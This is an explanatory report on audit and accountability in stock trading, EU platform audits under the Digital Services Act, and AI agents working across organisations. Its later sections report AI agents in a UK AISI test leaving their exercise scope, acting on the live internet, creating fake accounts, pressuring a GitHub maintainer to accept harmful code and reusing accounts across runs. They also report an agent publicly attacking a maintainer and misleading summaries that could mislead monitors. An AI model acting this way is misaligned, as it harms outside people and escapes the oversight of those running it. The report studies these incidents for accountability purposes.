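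In March 2026 the SEC approved a replacement funding model for two years. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains that the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the record's cost for each trade. A notice in the Federal Register proposes a fee of $0.000001 per share for the rest of 2026, so a broker would pay less than a tenth of a cent for the 700 shares in the example. Citadel Securities and the trade group sued again despite the small fees, and *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supports them.

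On 20 November 2026 the SEC published its latest plan, which proposes that it take over running the trail from the exchanges, have exchanges and brokers report to it directly, and pay for the system with money from Congress. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1. Brokers had asked for something similar in SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, and the American Securities Association has welcomed the plan.

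This would put one body in charge of both the budget and the results, which addresses the court's main complaint. It would do less to address concerns about surveillance, since the government would own the database outright. The trail would also depend on Congress funding it each year, and a regulator short of money might cut back on the records it needs only in a crisis.

### What the trail leaves out

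If the flash crash happened again, the SEC could trace stock market orders without first assembling the records. But the crash began in futures, which the audit trail doesn't cover. Regulators would still have to combine the trail with the futures exchange's records and work out which accounts in the two markets belonged to the same trader.

They would also have to find out why each program acted as it did. If the mutual fund company had sold shares instead of futures, the trail would contain its orders but not the instruction to sell 9% of the volume. An analyst might infer such a simple rule by comparing the sales with the previous minute's volume. This would be much harder with an AI model that weighs hundreds of inputs, and a complete list of its orders could fit many different explanations.

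The trail also doesn't show whether the result was acceptable. The mutual fund company had an ordinary reason to sell, and whether a market should let anyone sell so much so quickly is a question about market rules. Spoofing is illegal, but a prosecutor still has to prove that the trader meant to cancel the orders, and traders routinely cancel orders for legitimate reasons.

Financial authorities worry that AI will make firms act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that a flaw in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that firms using AI to trade could take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reported in October 2025 that its members were still at an early stage in monitoring the use of AI, including firms' dependence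 on a few suppliers. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee urged regulators to run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI.

The Consolidated Audit Trail could show that 50 firms sold the same shares within a second of one another, but not whether they had rented the same model or just read the same news. To find out, a regulator would need each firm's own records of which model and version it was using, matched to its orders.

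A rule that made firms use different models might not prevent a crash either. According to the joint report, the programs involved in the 2010 crash differed from one another. One sold in proportion to volume, others created volume by reselling, and the combination made the selling speed up.

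## The European Union's platform-by-platform audits of social risk

A complete record of trading doesn't show whether the result was acceptable to society. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) addresses that kind of question for online platforms by requiring the largest platforms and search engines to assess the harm their services could do to elections, public health, children and other public interests. They must also have an outside auditor check every year whether they have met their obligations. Each assessment and audit covers a single service.

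### The yearly cycle

These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. In 2025 they covered 23 platforms and two search engines, including Facebook, TikTok, Wikipedia, Zalando and Google Search. In August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the duties, added ChatGPT as a search engine and Roblox and Reddit as platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The three services have until the end of December to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

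| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 34 | The platform assesses its systemic risks every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | The platform takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | An independent auditor, whom the platform chooses and pays, gives an opinion on its compliance; the platform then reports how it will respond |
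| 40 | The platform gives approved researchers data for studying systemic risks |
| 42 | The platform publishes its assessment, the audit and its response |

Peers quotes the law's description of systemic risks as those "stemming from the design or functioning of their service and its related systems", or from the way people use it. The law lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression
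- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

"Systemic" here refers to how much of society a harm could affect, not how many companies contribute to it. If four apps together keep a teenager awake until 3 a.m., each company has to assess only the risk from its own app.

### Who audited whom, and what they concluded

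Platforms published the first 19 audit reports at the end of 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG wrote 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). EY audited YouTube, Google Search, Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok and AliExpress, and Deloitte audited Booking.com. The consultancy FTI audited X. Only AliExpress and X had changed auditors by the second round.

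An auditor can find that a platform's compliance with an obligation is positive, positive with comments, or negative, or can decline to reach a conclusion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts the results of the first two rounds. (KPMG was therefore counting some of its own opinions.)

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
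| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look harsh because a platform usually gets a negative one even if it fails only a few obligations. In 2025, only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion.

The fall from 11% to 6% is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. The three percentages add up to 100, so they leave out every obligation on which an auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor gives a platform 18 positive conclusions and two negative ones, so that 10% are negative. If next year's auditor reaches no conclusion on those two obligations, the negative rate drops to zero, even if the platform has changed nothing.

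The results for individual obligations in 2025 say more.

| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Keep minors safe | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Tell people who report content what the platform decided | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain how the recommender system works | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

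Auditors were toughest on an obligation they could test by checking whether a message went out on time. Fewer than a third of platforms got a clean opinion on assessing or reducing risks to society, but hardly any got a negative one. For keeping the supporting documents for their risk assessments, 87% got a clean opinion.

Albert's reading of the first round helps explain this. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. In at least three audits, for example, they recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but did not identify a feature that should have had one. Doing so would have required them to decide how much risk counts as critical.

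The third round was still incomplete when *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed it on 1 December 2026. FTI found that Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year running. Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents measure companies against the DSA's list of risks and don't establish whether users are safe.

### What auditors declined to judge

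In the first round, auditors reached no conclusion about systemic risk at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the Commission was investigating those platforms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong to an industry group, the European Contact Group, which advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. The group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

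FTI ignored this advice when it audited X and concluded that X had failed to assess and reduce its risks properly. X told FTI it had assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. The policy limits how widely borderline posts spread, but it also leaves more of them online, which could add to the risk.

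X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, saying that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO reached no conclusion on the obligations under investigation, and X's 2025 report contained no negative opinions on individual obligations.

Changing auditors is not improper in itself, and other EU laws require companies to do it periodically to protect independence. The industry group's argument is less convincing. Any auditor may lack evidence that others hold, which is a reason to state the basis for an opinion rather than withhold it. Since the Commission investigates where it already suspects a breach, following the group's advice leaves readers without an auditor's opinion in the areas where they most need one. Albert wrote in December 2025 that the Commission had not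 formally addressed the practice.

### KPMG's audit of TikTok's recommender system

TikTok's "For You" feed is a recommender system, software that chooses what each user sees next. The DSA requires platforms to explain the main factors behind these choices, let users change their options, and offer at least one version that doesn't use profiling (predicting a person's interests from personal data).

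In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors tested these duties at TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in the first round of audits. All the auditors followed a general standard for assurance work, whose methods come from financial auditing. They can inspect documents, settings and samples of code, watch staff carry out a procedure, question managers, ask third parties for confirmation, or repeat a procedure themselves. These methods suit an accounting system that stays the same through the year, but a recommender system keeps learning from new data, and its engineers keep changing it.

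KPMG had to decide whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the audit period. It could not tell whether the feed had changed appropriately when users chose different options, because it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes made". KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion.

EY reached positive conclusions on the same duty at the other three platforms. At YouTube, it compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced them. At Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the setting existed and that users could find it easily. Solarova and colleagues point out that KPMG's client did worse because KPMG admitted a difficulty that EY must also have faced. However, the researchers worked from the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe further tests.

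An audit's result can depend heavily on the test used. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers run accounts that linger on sad videos until these make up 40% of the feed. The share is 5% for accounts that watch everything equally. When the researchers turn personalisation off, the share falls from 40% to 38%.

| Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the setting exist? | Yes | Pass |
| Does the feed change? | Yes, by 2 percentage points | Pass |
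| Does the feed become like that of an account with no such history? | No, 38% compared with 5% | Fail |

Solarova and colleagues want audits to include simulations of this kind, which auditors could repeat throughout the year. That would address KPMG's difficulty better than interviewing TikTok's engineers again. It would also make auditors less reliant on the platform's own explanations, which can be wrong. One study they cite found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. But small choices, such as how long each session lasts, can change a simulation's results, and test accounts can't show whether a platform harms its users' mental health.

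No platform received a negative opinion on its recommender duties in 2025, but on 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed breaches the DSA. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image, and this can damage mental health. In February the Commission had also objected to features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

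The audits and the Commission's finding can both be right, because the recommender duties concern explanation and choice, and a platform can explain a harmful feed clearly and let users turn it off. The harm belongs under systemic risk, where KPMG had declined to reach a conclusion in the first round. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's risk assessments had identified some of the problems, but the Commission's investigators thought the company had not analysed them properly.

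TikTok rejects the finding, replying that the Commission's statements are fundamentally untrue and that users can directly manage what they see (李, 2026, *欧盟初步判定TikTok推荐机制或违反《数字服务法》*, "EU preliminarily finds that TikTok's recommendation mechanism may breach the Digital Services Act"). It had called the February finding "categorically false" (Lexology Pro, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). The law firm Slaughter and May asks what the Commission must prove before it can force a redesign that could destroy much of a platform's value to creators and advertisers. The Commission has yet to answer that, because the finding isn't final.

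### Harms that cross platforms

One platform's records may be enough to show a rabbit-hole effect, because the same feed learns from the user and chooses the next video. They are not enough to measure a teenager's total exposure across platforms. If four apps each remind users to take a break after 60 minutes a day, a teenager could spend almost four hours a day on them without seeing a reminder.

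| | App A | App B | App C | App D | Total | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teenager | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 200 minutes | None |
| Second teenager | 80 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 minutes | One |

Four auditors could each confirm that the reminder works as described, even though the teenager who spends two and a half times as long online never sees one. A company that owns several platforms could sometimes detect this combined use. Meta, which owns both Facebook and Instagram, may be able to work out how long a person spends on the two together, but EY audited them separately and wrote two nearly identical reports.

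Coordinated campaigns can also escape notice by spreading across platforms. If each platform investigates only groups of 500 or more accounts that act together, somebody with 900 fake accounts can put 300 on each of three platforms and avoid investigation on all of them. Other campaigns can do most of their damage on one platform. Solarova and colleagues describe how TikTok's recommender system, helped by networks of fake accounts, appears to have made a little-known candidate much more visible in Romania in 2024. An audit of TikTok alone could have looked for this effect.

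Measures on one platform can also move a harm to another. Pornhub refuses to verify the age of all its visitors, partly on the grounds that they would go to less safe sites. FTI rejected this reasoning, which is fair, since Pornhub has a duty to protect minors on its own service whatever other sites do. Pornhub's prediction could still be correct. If age checks kept out 100 minors and 80 of them went to sites without checks, only 20 fewer minors would be watching pornography, but auditors who examined only Pornhub would see a fall of 100 and could not tell that 80 had gone elsewhere.

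Companies may also attribute a risk to one another. In its 2026 assessment, X accepted that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce. According to Scott and Jahangir, however, X mostly treated the images as coming from elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, produced such images.

### The law's partial answers

The DSA also requires the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks across platforms and the best ways to reduce them. The second report, from July 2026 (European Board for Digital Services, 2026), draws on the published risk assessments and audits of all 25 services, along with independent studies and evidence from civil society groups.

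The report does describe harms that cross platforms. For example, sellers on online marketplaces arrange fake reviews through social media, and some marketplaces search those sites for the deals. Some companies also share data with one another to detect coordinated fake accounts. But the report covers risks rather than harm that has occurred, and it doesn't assess whether any platform has complied with the law. It also doesn't identify any measure as good practice, although the law calls for best practices, but the Board says later editions will try to. A regulator could use the report to decide which harms need a joint investigation, but the report doesn't measure anyone's total exposure.

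In a crisis, the Commission can also order platforms to respond. Platforms can join voluntary crisis protocols as well, and auditors check whether participants follow them. These measures could help coordinate several companies during an emergency, but they don't cover everyday use, such as a teenager's ordinary evening online.

Researchers' access to data is more promising, because a researcher can ask several platforms for the same kind of data and combine it. The detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect only on 29 October 2025, so the 2025 audits either skipped the subject or examined platforms' policies for handling requests without any actual requests to test them on. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok was not giving researchers adequate access to public data.

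Platforms must also keep a searchable public record of the advertisements they show. Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the Commission's view that these records are critical for detecting scams and coordinated information operations. Someone could search several platforms' records for the same advertiser, if each record is complete.

Even with all this data, a researcher could not easily recognise the same teenager on four apps. A single code for each person, like the one for investors in the Consolidated Audit Trail, would solve this, but using it to track everything Europeans watch and read would seriously invade their privacy. Recruiting volunteers to record what they see on all their apps would be less intrusive. Solarova and colleagues mention this as an established research method, and researchers can use it without any platform's permission, though volunteers may differ from other users.

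### Enforcement so far

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its decisions so far have each concerned one company.

| Company | Decision | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Transparency, including an incomplete record of advertisements |
| AliExpress | €550 million fine, July 2026 | Illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
| Temu | €200 million fine; the Commission accepted its action plan in October 2026 | Illegal products |
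| TikTok | Preliminary findings, February and November 2026 | Addictive design and the "For You" feed |
| Meta | Preliminary finding, 3 December 2026 | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram |

Under its plan, Temu will use "reliable metrics" to find out whether its measures reduce the spread of illegal goods, and will examine whether its recommender systems increase it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). The auditors had mostly avoided such questions about effects.

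The case against Meta comes closest to dealing with several operators. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times. A typical scam starts with an advertisement on Facebook, continues on a fraudulent website and ends with a payment. Meta has records of the advertiser, while the victim's bank has records of the payment and perhaps a complaint. The Commission therefore suggests that Meta exchange warning signs with banks and other trusted organisations. This could stop some scams before anyone pays. To help Meta measure the losses, however, a bank would need to know which advertisement the customer had clicked on.

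The Commission also says that Meta identified the scam risk in its first four annual assessments, and that the risk remained largely unchanged. EY had withheld its conclusion on systemic risk in the first round, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in the second. The Commission relied on public evidence, Meta's answers to its questions, and complaints that the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators passed on. Meta can still reply, and the Commission will consult the Board before deciding.

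### What critics want changed

Audits are hard to compare because they lack common benchmarks. The DSA forbids advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Meta's auditors took this to mean the age the user had entered, so a 12-year-old who typed 18 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed that the platform distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found similar variation in how audits of eight platforms assessed labels for influencers' paid posts. Platforms often set the benchmarks themselves, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

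Auditors have some excuse, because the Commission's rules require only that evidence be relevant, sufficient and reliable, and KPMG says that the systemic risk obligations need further guidance. Solarova and colleagues accept that very detailed standards could be too rigid for such different platforms. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, published in July 2025, show that guidance can work, at least on paper. Most companies now compare their own practices with them. Meta says it has "fully integrated" them, and an auditor can now check that claim against the published text.

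Solarova and colleagues mention compulsory rotation of audit firms and state-funded auditing bodies as ways to make auditors less dependent on their clients. A public body that assigned the auditor would have prevented what happened at X, but rotation alone would not have, because X could still have chosen BDO.

Civil society groups complain that the assessments have improved little. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how the second set of reports dealt with risks to public debate and elections. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) questions whether the exercise is useful. The DSA's preamble says that platforms should involve affected groups and independent experts "where appropriate", which leaves platforms a lot of discretion. The Board responds in part by using these groups' evidence in its yearly report, which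 includes risks that platforms missed if several independent experts have confirmed them. But the report comes after the platforms have finished their assessments and the auditors have given their opinions.

Outside groups could contribute earlier through audits based on risk scenarios, as Solarova and colleagues describe. The auditors plan the audit, define a scenario, decide what to measure and evaluate the results, with affected people taking part. A youth organisation might propose a scenario in which a 14-year-old with an eating disorder moves between YouTube, Instagram and Facebook in one evening. EY has audited all three platforms, so it could run the same test on each and, if Google and Meta let it combine the results, add up what the teenager would see.

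## AI agents that act across several organisations

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal a person has set, but chooses the steps itself. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an agent can also recruit other AI systems as assistants, make payments and start transactions. The organisations involved can change from one task to the next, so an auditor may not know in advance which ones to test, as they would when testing a fixed group of platforms.

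The language models described in the rent-setting section each set prices for one seller. An agent can also hand its work to an agent at another company. A shop's agent might order 500 kettles from a manufacturer's agent, which books a lorry through a freight company's agent. Each agent sees only part of the deal. A person at the freight company might phone the factory about an odd-looking certificate, whereas an agent may accept the word "inspected" in a report without checking it.

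Suppose the manufacturer's agent and the shop's agent each catch 90% of faulty batches when they check for themselves. If both check independently, 1% of faulty batches get through. If the shop's agent relies on the manufacturer's report instead, 10% get through. An auditor who tested either agent alone would measure 90% in both cases.

### Six agents and one defect

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a chain of this kind to test whether an investigator could trace a fault from the agents' reports. Six agents handled raw-material certification, manufacture, quality inspection, freight, distribution and retail intake. Each could see only the information available at its own step, and then reported whether anything looked wrong and, if so, where the problem had probably started.

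The experiment used 480 base cases, each with one planted defect, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. The defect entered at one of the first five steps, with 96 cases for each step. Every case also had a twin with no defect. Arslan varied whether one, three or six companies owned the steps, and whether the instructions made reporting problems each agent's own duty or a shared one. Control instructions used the same individual or shared wording, but about paperwork. With five repetitions, the experiment took 345,600 requests for each of two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

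The results did not support Arslan's prediction that shared responsibility would make the agents worse at raising the alarm, and increasingly so as more companies took part. On a measure that subtracts false alarms from correct ones, the predicted effect was within two percentage points of zero for both models, which chance could easily explain.

The agents missed many defects, whatever their instructions. In defective cases with six companies, the average agent raised the alarm 17.1% of the time with GPT-4.1 mini and 12.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates include agents that acted before the defect entered and could not have noticed it. Arslan also screened seven other models, and three of them never raised the alarm in 300 requests. Their reports were complete and coherent, so a company that only checked whether its agent had filed a report would have seen nothing wrong.

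### An auditor that repeats the accusation

Arslan then added what the paper calls an accountability layer, in which another language model acted as auditor. It read the six reports and tried to name the step where the defect had entered. The table shows how often the auditor was right, depending on what it read and on whether any agent had named the true step. A random guess among the five possible steps would be right 20% of the time.

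| What the auditor read | GPT agents named the true step | GPT agents did not | Claude agents named the true step | Claude agents did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' full reports | 70.5% | 4.1% | 80.6% | 8.7% |
| The same reports without the suspected step | 55.7% | 45.2% | 71.6% | 35.4% |
| The original documents | 76.7% | 60.3% | 69.1% | 69.4% |

When the agents were wrong, the auditor did much worse with their full reports than it would have by guessing, because it nearly always chose one of the steps they had blamed. In these cases, deleting the clause that named the suspected step raised the auditor's accuracy from 4.1% to 45.2% for the GPT agents. But deleting it lowered accuracy when the agents were right.

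Whether to delete the clause therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. If w is the share of cases where no agent names the true step, the change in accuracy is

Δ = w × G − (1 − w) × L

where G is the gain when the agents are wrong and L is the loss when they are right. For the GPT agents, G is about 41 points and L about 15, so deletion helps if w is above 26%. It was about 59%. For the Claude agents the break-even point is about 25% and w was 27%, so the deletion made almost no difference overall.

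Giving the auditor the original documents is the better remedy. An auditor who read them was right in 60% to 77% of cases, whatever the agents had said. In a real supply chain, however, those documents belong to several companies, and an auditor may only be able to get the agents' reports.

Stronger auditors had the same weakness. In cases where the GPT agents were wrong, GPT-5 was right 5.0% of the time with the full reports and 28.1% of the time when the clause naming the suspected step was deleted. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 13.5% and 52.5%. Arslan repeated the experiment with a software supply chain, where deleting the clause improved accuracy even more when the agents were wrong and did not clearly reduce it when they were right.

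The auditor also passed on false alarms. When an agent raised an alarm about a case with no defect, the auditor blamed an innocent party 34.4% of the time with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents. It accused no one in the 7,996 cases with no defect where every agent stayed silent. Arslan takes this as a sign that the auditor rarely starts an accusation itself, but accusing no one was the correct answer in those cases. Defective cases that every agent missed would be a fairer test, and the comparison does not separate them from other defective cases.

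The auditor's instructions also affected what it reported. An earlier version included the statement that someone had introduced a defect. With that version, the auditor reported a defect in 62.3% of the silent, defect-free cases for one model and 83.3% for the other. A regulator who asks an AI auditor which company caused a problem may get a name even if nothing went wrong.

When six companies shared the chain, GPT agents correctly identified the step where a defect entered in 37.2% of cases where another company was at fault, but in only 6.1% where their own was. This difference came from the agents' positions in the chain rather than from companies shifting the blame. The agent at the step where a defect enters sees it in the incoming material and assumes it came from earlier in the chain. The same pattern appeared when one company owned all six steps, so a wrong accusation against a supplier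 is weak evidence of bad faith.

The agents never read one another's reports, so the experiment shows only an auditor trusting agents. It also involved no real companies with money at stake, whose agents might have a reason to hide faults. Both chain models were fairly weak. The test of the deleted clause was not part of the original plan, although its result held up in several repetitions. A human rater thought it was arguable whether the missing record mattered in 10 of 20 sampled defective cases, so some of the agents' silence may have been reasonable.

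### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, agents acted against real people outside the organisation running them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well seven models could solve hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In ten of them, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

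AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and, as a trusted testing partner, was able to switch off the developers' filters against dangerous uses. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also ruled out the intended solution. But AISI accepts that this doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with correct instructions also went out of bounds. The model's training, which its developer controlled, and the test's design, which AISI controlled, both contributed.

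| Who | What they could see | What they had to learn from others |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | The agents' transcripts, their instructions and the network traffic | How Anthropic had trained the model |
| Anthropic | How it had trained the model | What had happened in AISI's test |
| GitHub | The accounts and what they posted on its site | That agents in a government test were behind them |
| The maintainer | The proposed code and the messages about it | Who had sent them, and why |

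The maintainer had the least information but made the right decision, because the code was good evidence. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure environment. Red Sky Alliance adds that GitHub does not run automatic checks on a newcomer's code until a maintainer approves them, which gave the reviewer a chance to catch the suspect code.

The agents' activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI discovered it when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It then informed GitHub, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI published its report on 4 August. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms of service.

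The runs were not independent of one another, although AISI had intended them to be. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the instructions and used the accounts. Someone who read only a later run's transcript would see the agent using an account it had not created, and would need the earlier transcript to find out where the account came from.

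### Two accounts of the same transcripts

AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and a technical report on 23 October, the same day Anthropic (2026) published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The two organisations agree that internet access was on, that the filters were off and that Mythos 5 went out of bounds, which it did in nine of its 43 runs. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", so the developer did not blame only the test.

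According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed to newer models' better behaviour, while AISI cannot rule out that these models were cautious because they recognised a test.

AISI's evidence comes from 100 simulated scenarios. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 considered whether it was in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. These figures fit both explanations, so AISI's caution seems justified. Anthropic's training records might help decide between the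 explanations, but AISI says it lacks detailed information about the training.

Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 carried on in all 25 runs. But when the researchers separately asked it whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope, it answered yes more often than not with only about four clarifications. An auditor who relied only on those answers would have wrongly expected the model to stop.

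An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary, so each report feeds into the next. In the original run, Mythos 5's summary misleadingly described real people as part of a simulation. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms before their replays, and the model still attacked, so the wording cannot be the whole explanation. But anyone who relied on the summary would have inherited the mistake, much as Arslan's auditor inherited false accusations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a similar problem at Anthropic, where an automated monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

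The two accounts are not fully independent, because AISI and Anthropic read the same transcripts and discussed their findings. Each was also examining its own work as well as the other's. Their agreement is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of the causes. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. This kind of cooperation depends partly on the developers' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that the two companies would not give AISI access to test new models.

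### Would identifiers and signed logs help?

One remedy is to give each agent an identifier, a code that it would present to every outside service and that a registry could trace to its operator. GitHub could then have seen that one agent was behind several accounts, and contacted AISI directly. The maintainer would not need to know the operator's name. GitHub could see only the code, and ask the registry for the name after a complaint, as regulators now ask brokers for investors' names.

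An agent that creates fake accounts may also leave out its identifier. To prevent this, GitHub would have to refuse any account without either an agent identifier or proof that its owner is human. Every human user would then have to provide that proof, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Voluntary identifiers are still useful for honest operators, because they make it easier to report an agent that has gone wrong.

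Some agents act against outsiders in real use. Anthropic describes a case where a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer. If an agent has no identifier, someone in that position may be unable to find out which operator to complain to.

Signed logs would provide evidence of what each agent did. The organisation that runs an agent adds a digital signature to every entry, which shows who made the entry and that nobody has altered it since. If two organisations' agents interact and both organisations sign their logs, neither could later deny what its agent had sent or received. Ojewale and colleagues proposed a similar tamper-evident log for a bank and its model provider.

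But a signature does not make an entry true. If an agent in Arslan's experiment had signed its accusation against an innocent supplier, the auditor could have verified the signature, but the accusation would still have been false. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an auditor can read the observations on their own. Having both companies record each handover, as brokers do in the stock market's audit trail, would also help. If the manufacturer logs 500 kettles sent and the freight company logs 480 received, the problem lies between them, regardless of what either agent concluded. Comparing these records would not catch an error that both agents had copied from the same certificate.

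Privacy is a serious problem because an agent's log can include emails, customer details and the names of people who never agreed to deal with the agent. AISI and Anthropic handled this by letting a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, while a larger group read redacted versions. That is practical for two organisations and one incident. With six companies and thousands of transactions a day, each company would do better to keep its own log and share only the codes that link the entries, until someone has a reason to ask for more.

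### Who reports an incident

Shared incident reports would let one organisation learn from another's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily an incident can go unnoticed. On 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests, the company disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a fourth case, which dated from January. All four happened in tests run by the same evaluation partner, where a mistake had connected the models to the internet.

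Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported a similar case at OpenAI. Its testing partner, Irregular, had found a test in which the models had internet access by mistake. The test involved an invented company, and the models hacked the website of a real company with the same name. If someone had noticed the January incident at once and told other testers, AISI would have had a reason to reconsider internet access before July. AISI might still have kept it, since it had allowed access deliberately.

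Searching for incidents can be expensive. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them, but found no further case of similar or worse severity. A small company could not afford such a search, but the result suggests it might not need one if it keeps a list of which agents have internet access and checks those first.

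A company may also fear that an honest report will be used against it in court. The Record noted that the disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. As a compromise, a law could stop courts from using the report against the company but leave the underlying logs available to people who were harmed. Protecting the logs as well would go too far, because people outside the company often have no other evidence.

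### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Reed and colleagues argue that regulators can no longer assume that the company using an AI system understands its risks and can control them. Suppliers may keep what they know confidential or be unaware of a risk they have created. Some risks can arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, so no supplier could have found them alone. Cobbe and colleagues had made a similar point about supply chains.

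They propose that the company using the AI should remain the main party responsible, but that its suppliers should have duties too. Each one's share would depend on its contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. (Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.)

The proposal would give AISI the main duty in the July incident, because it chose the test conditions and could have limited internet access. Anthropic would have a duty covering the model's training and the choice of who may switch off its filters. GitHub controlled only its own site, and the maintainer had no part in creating the risk.

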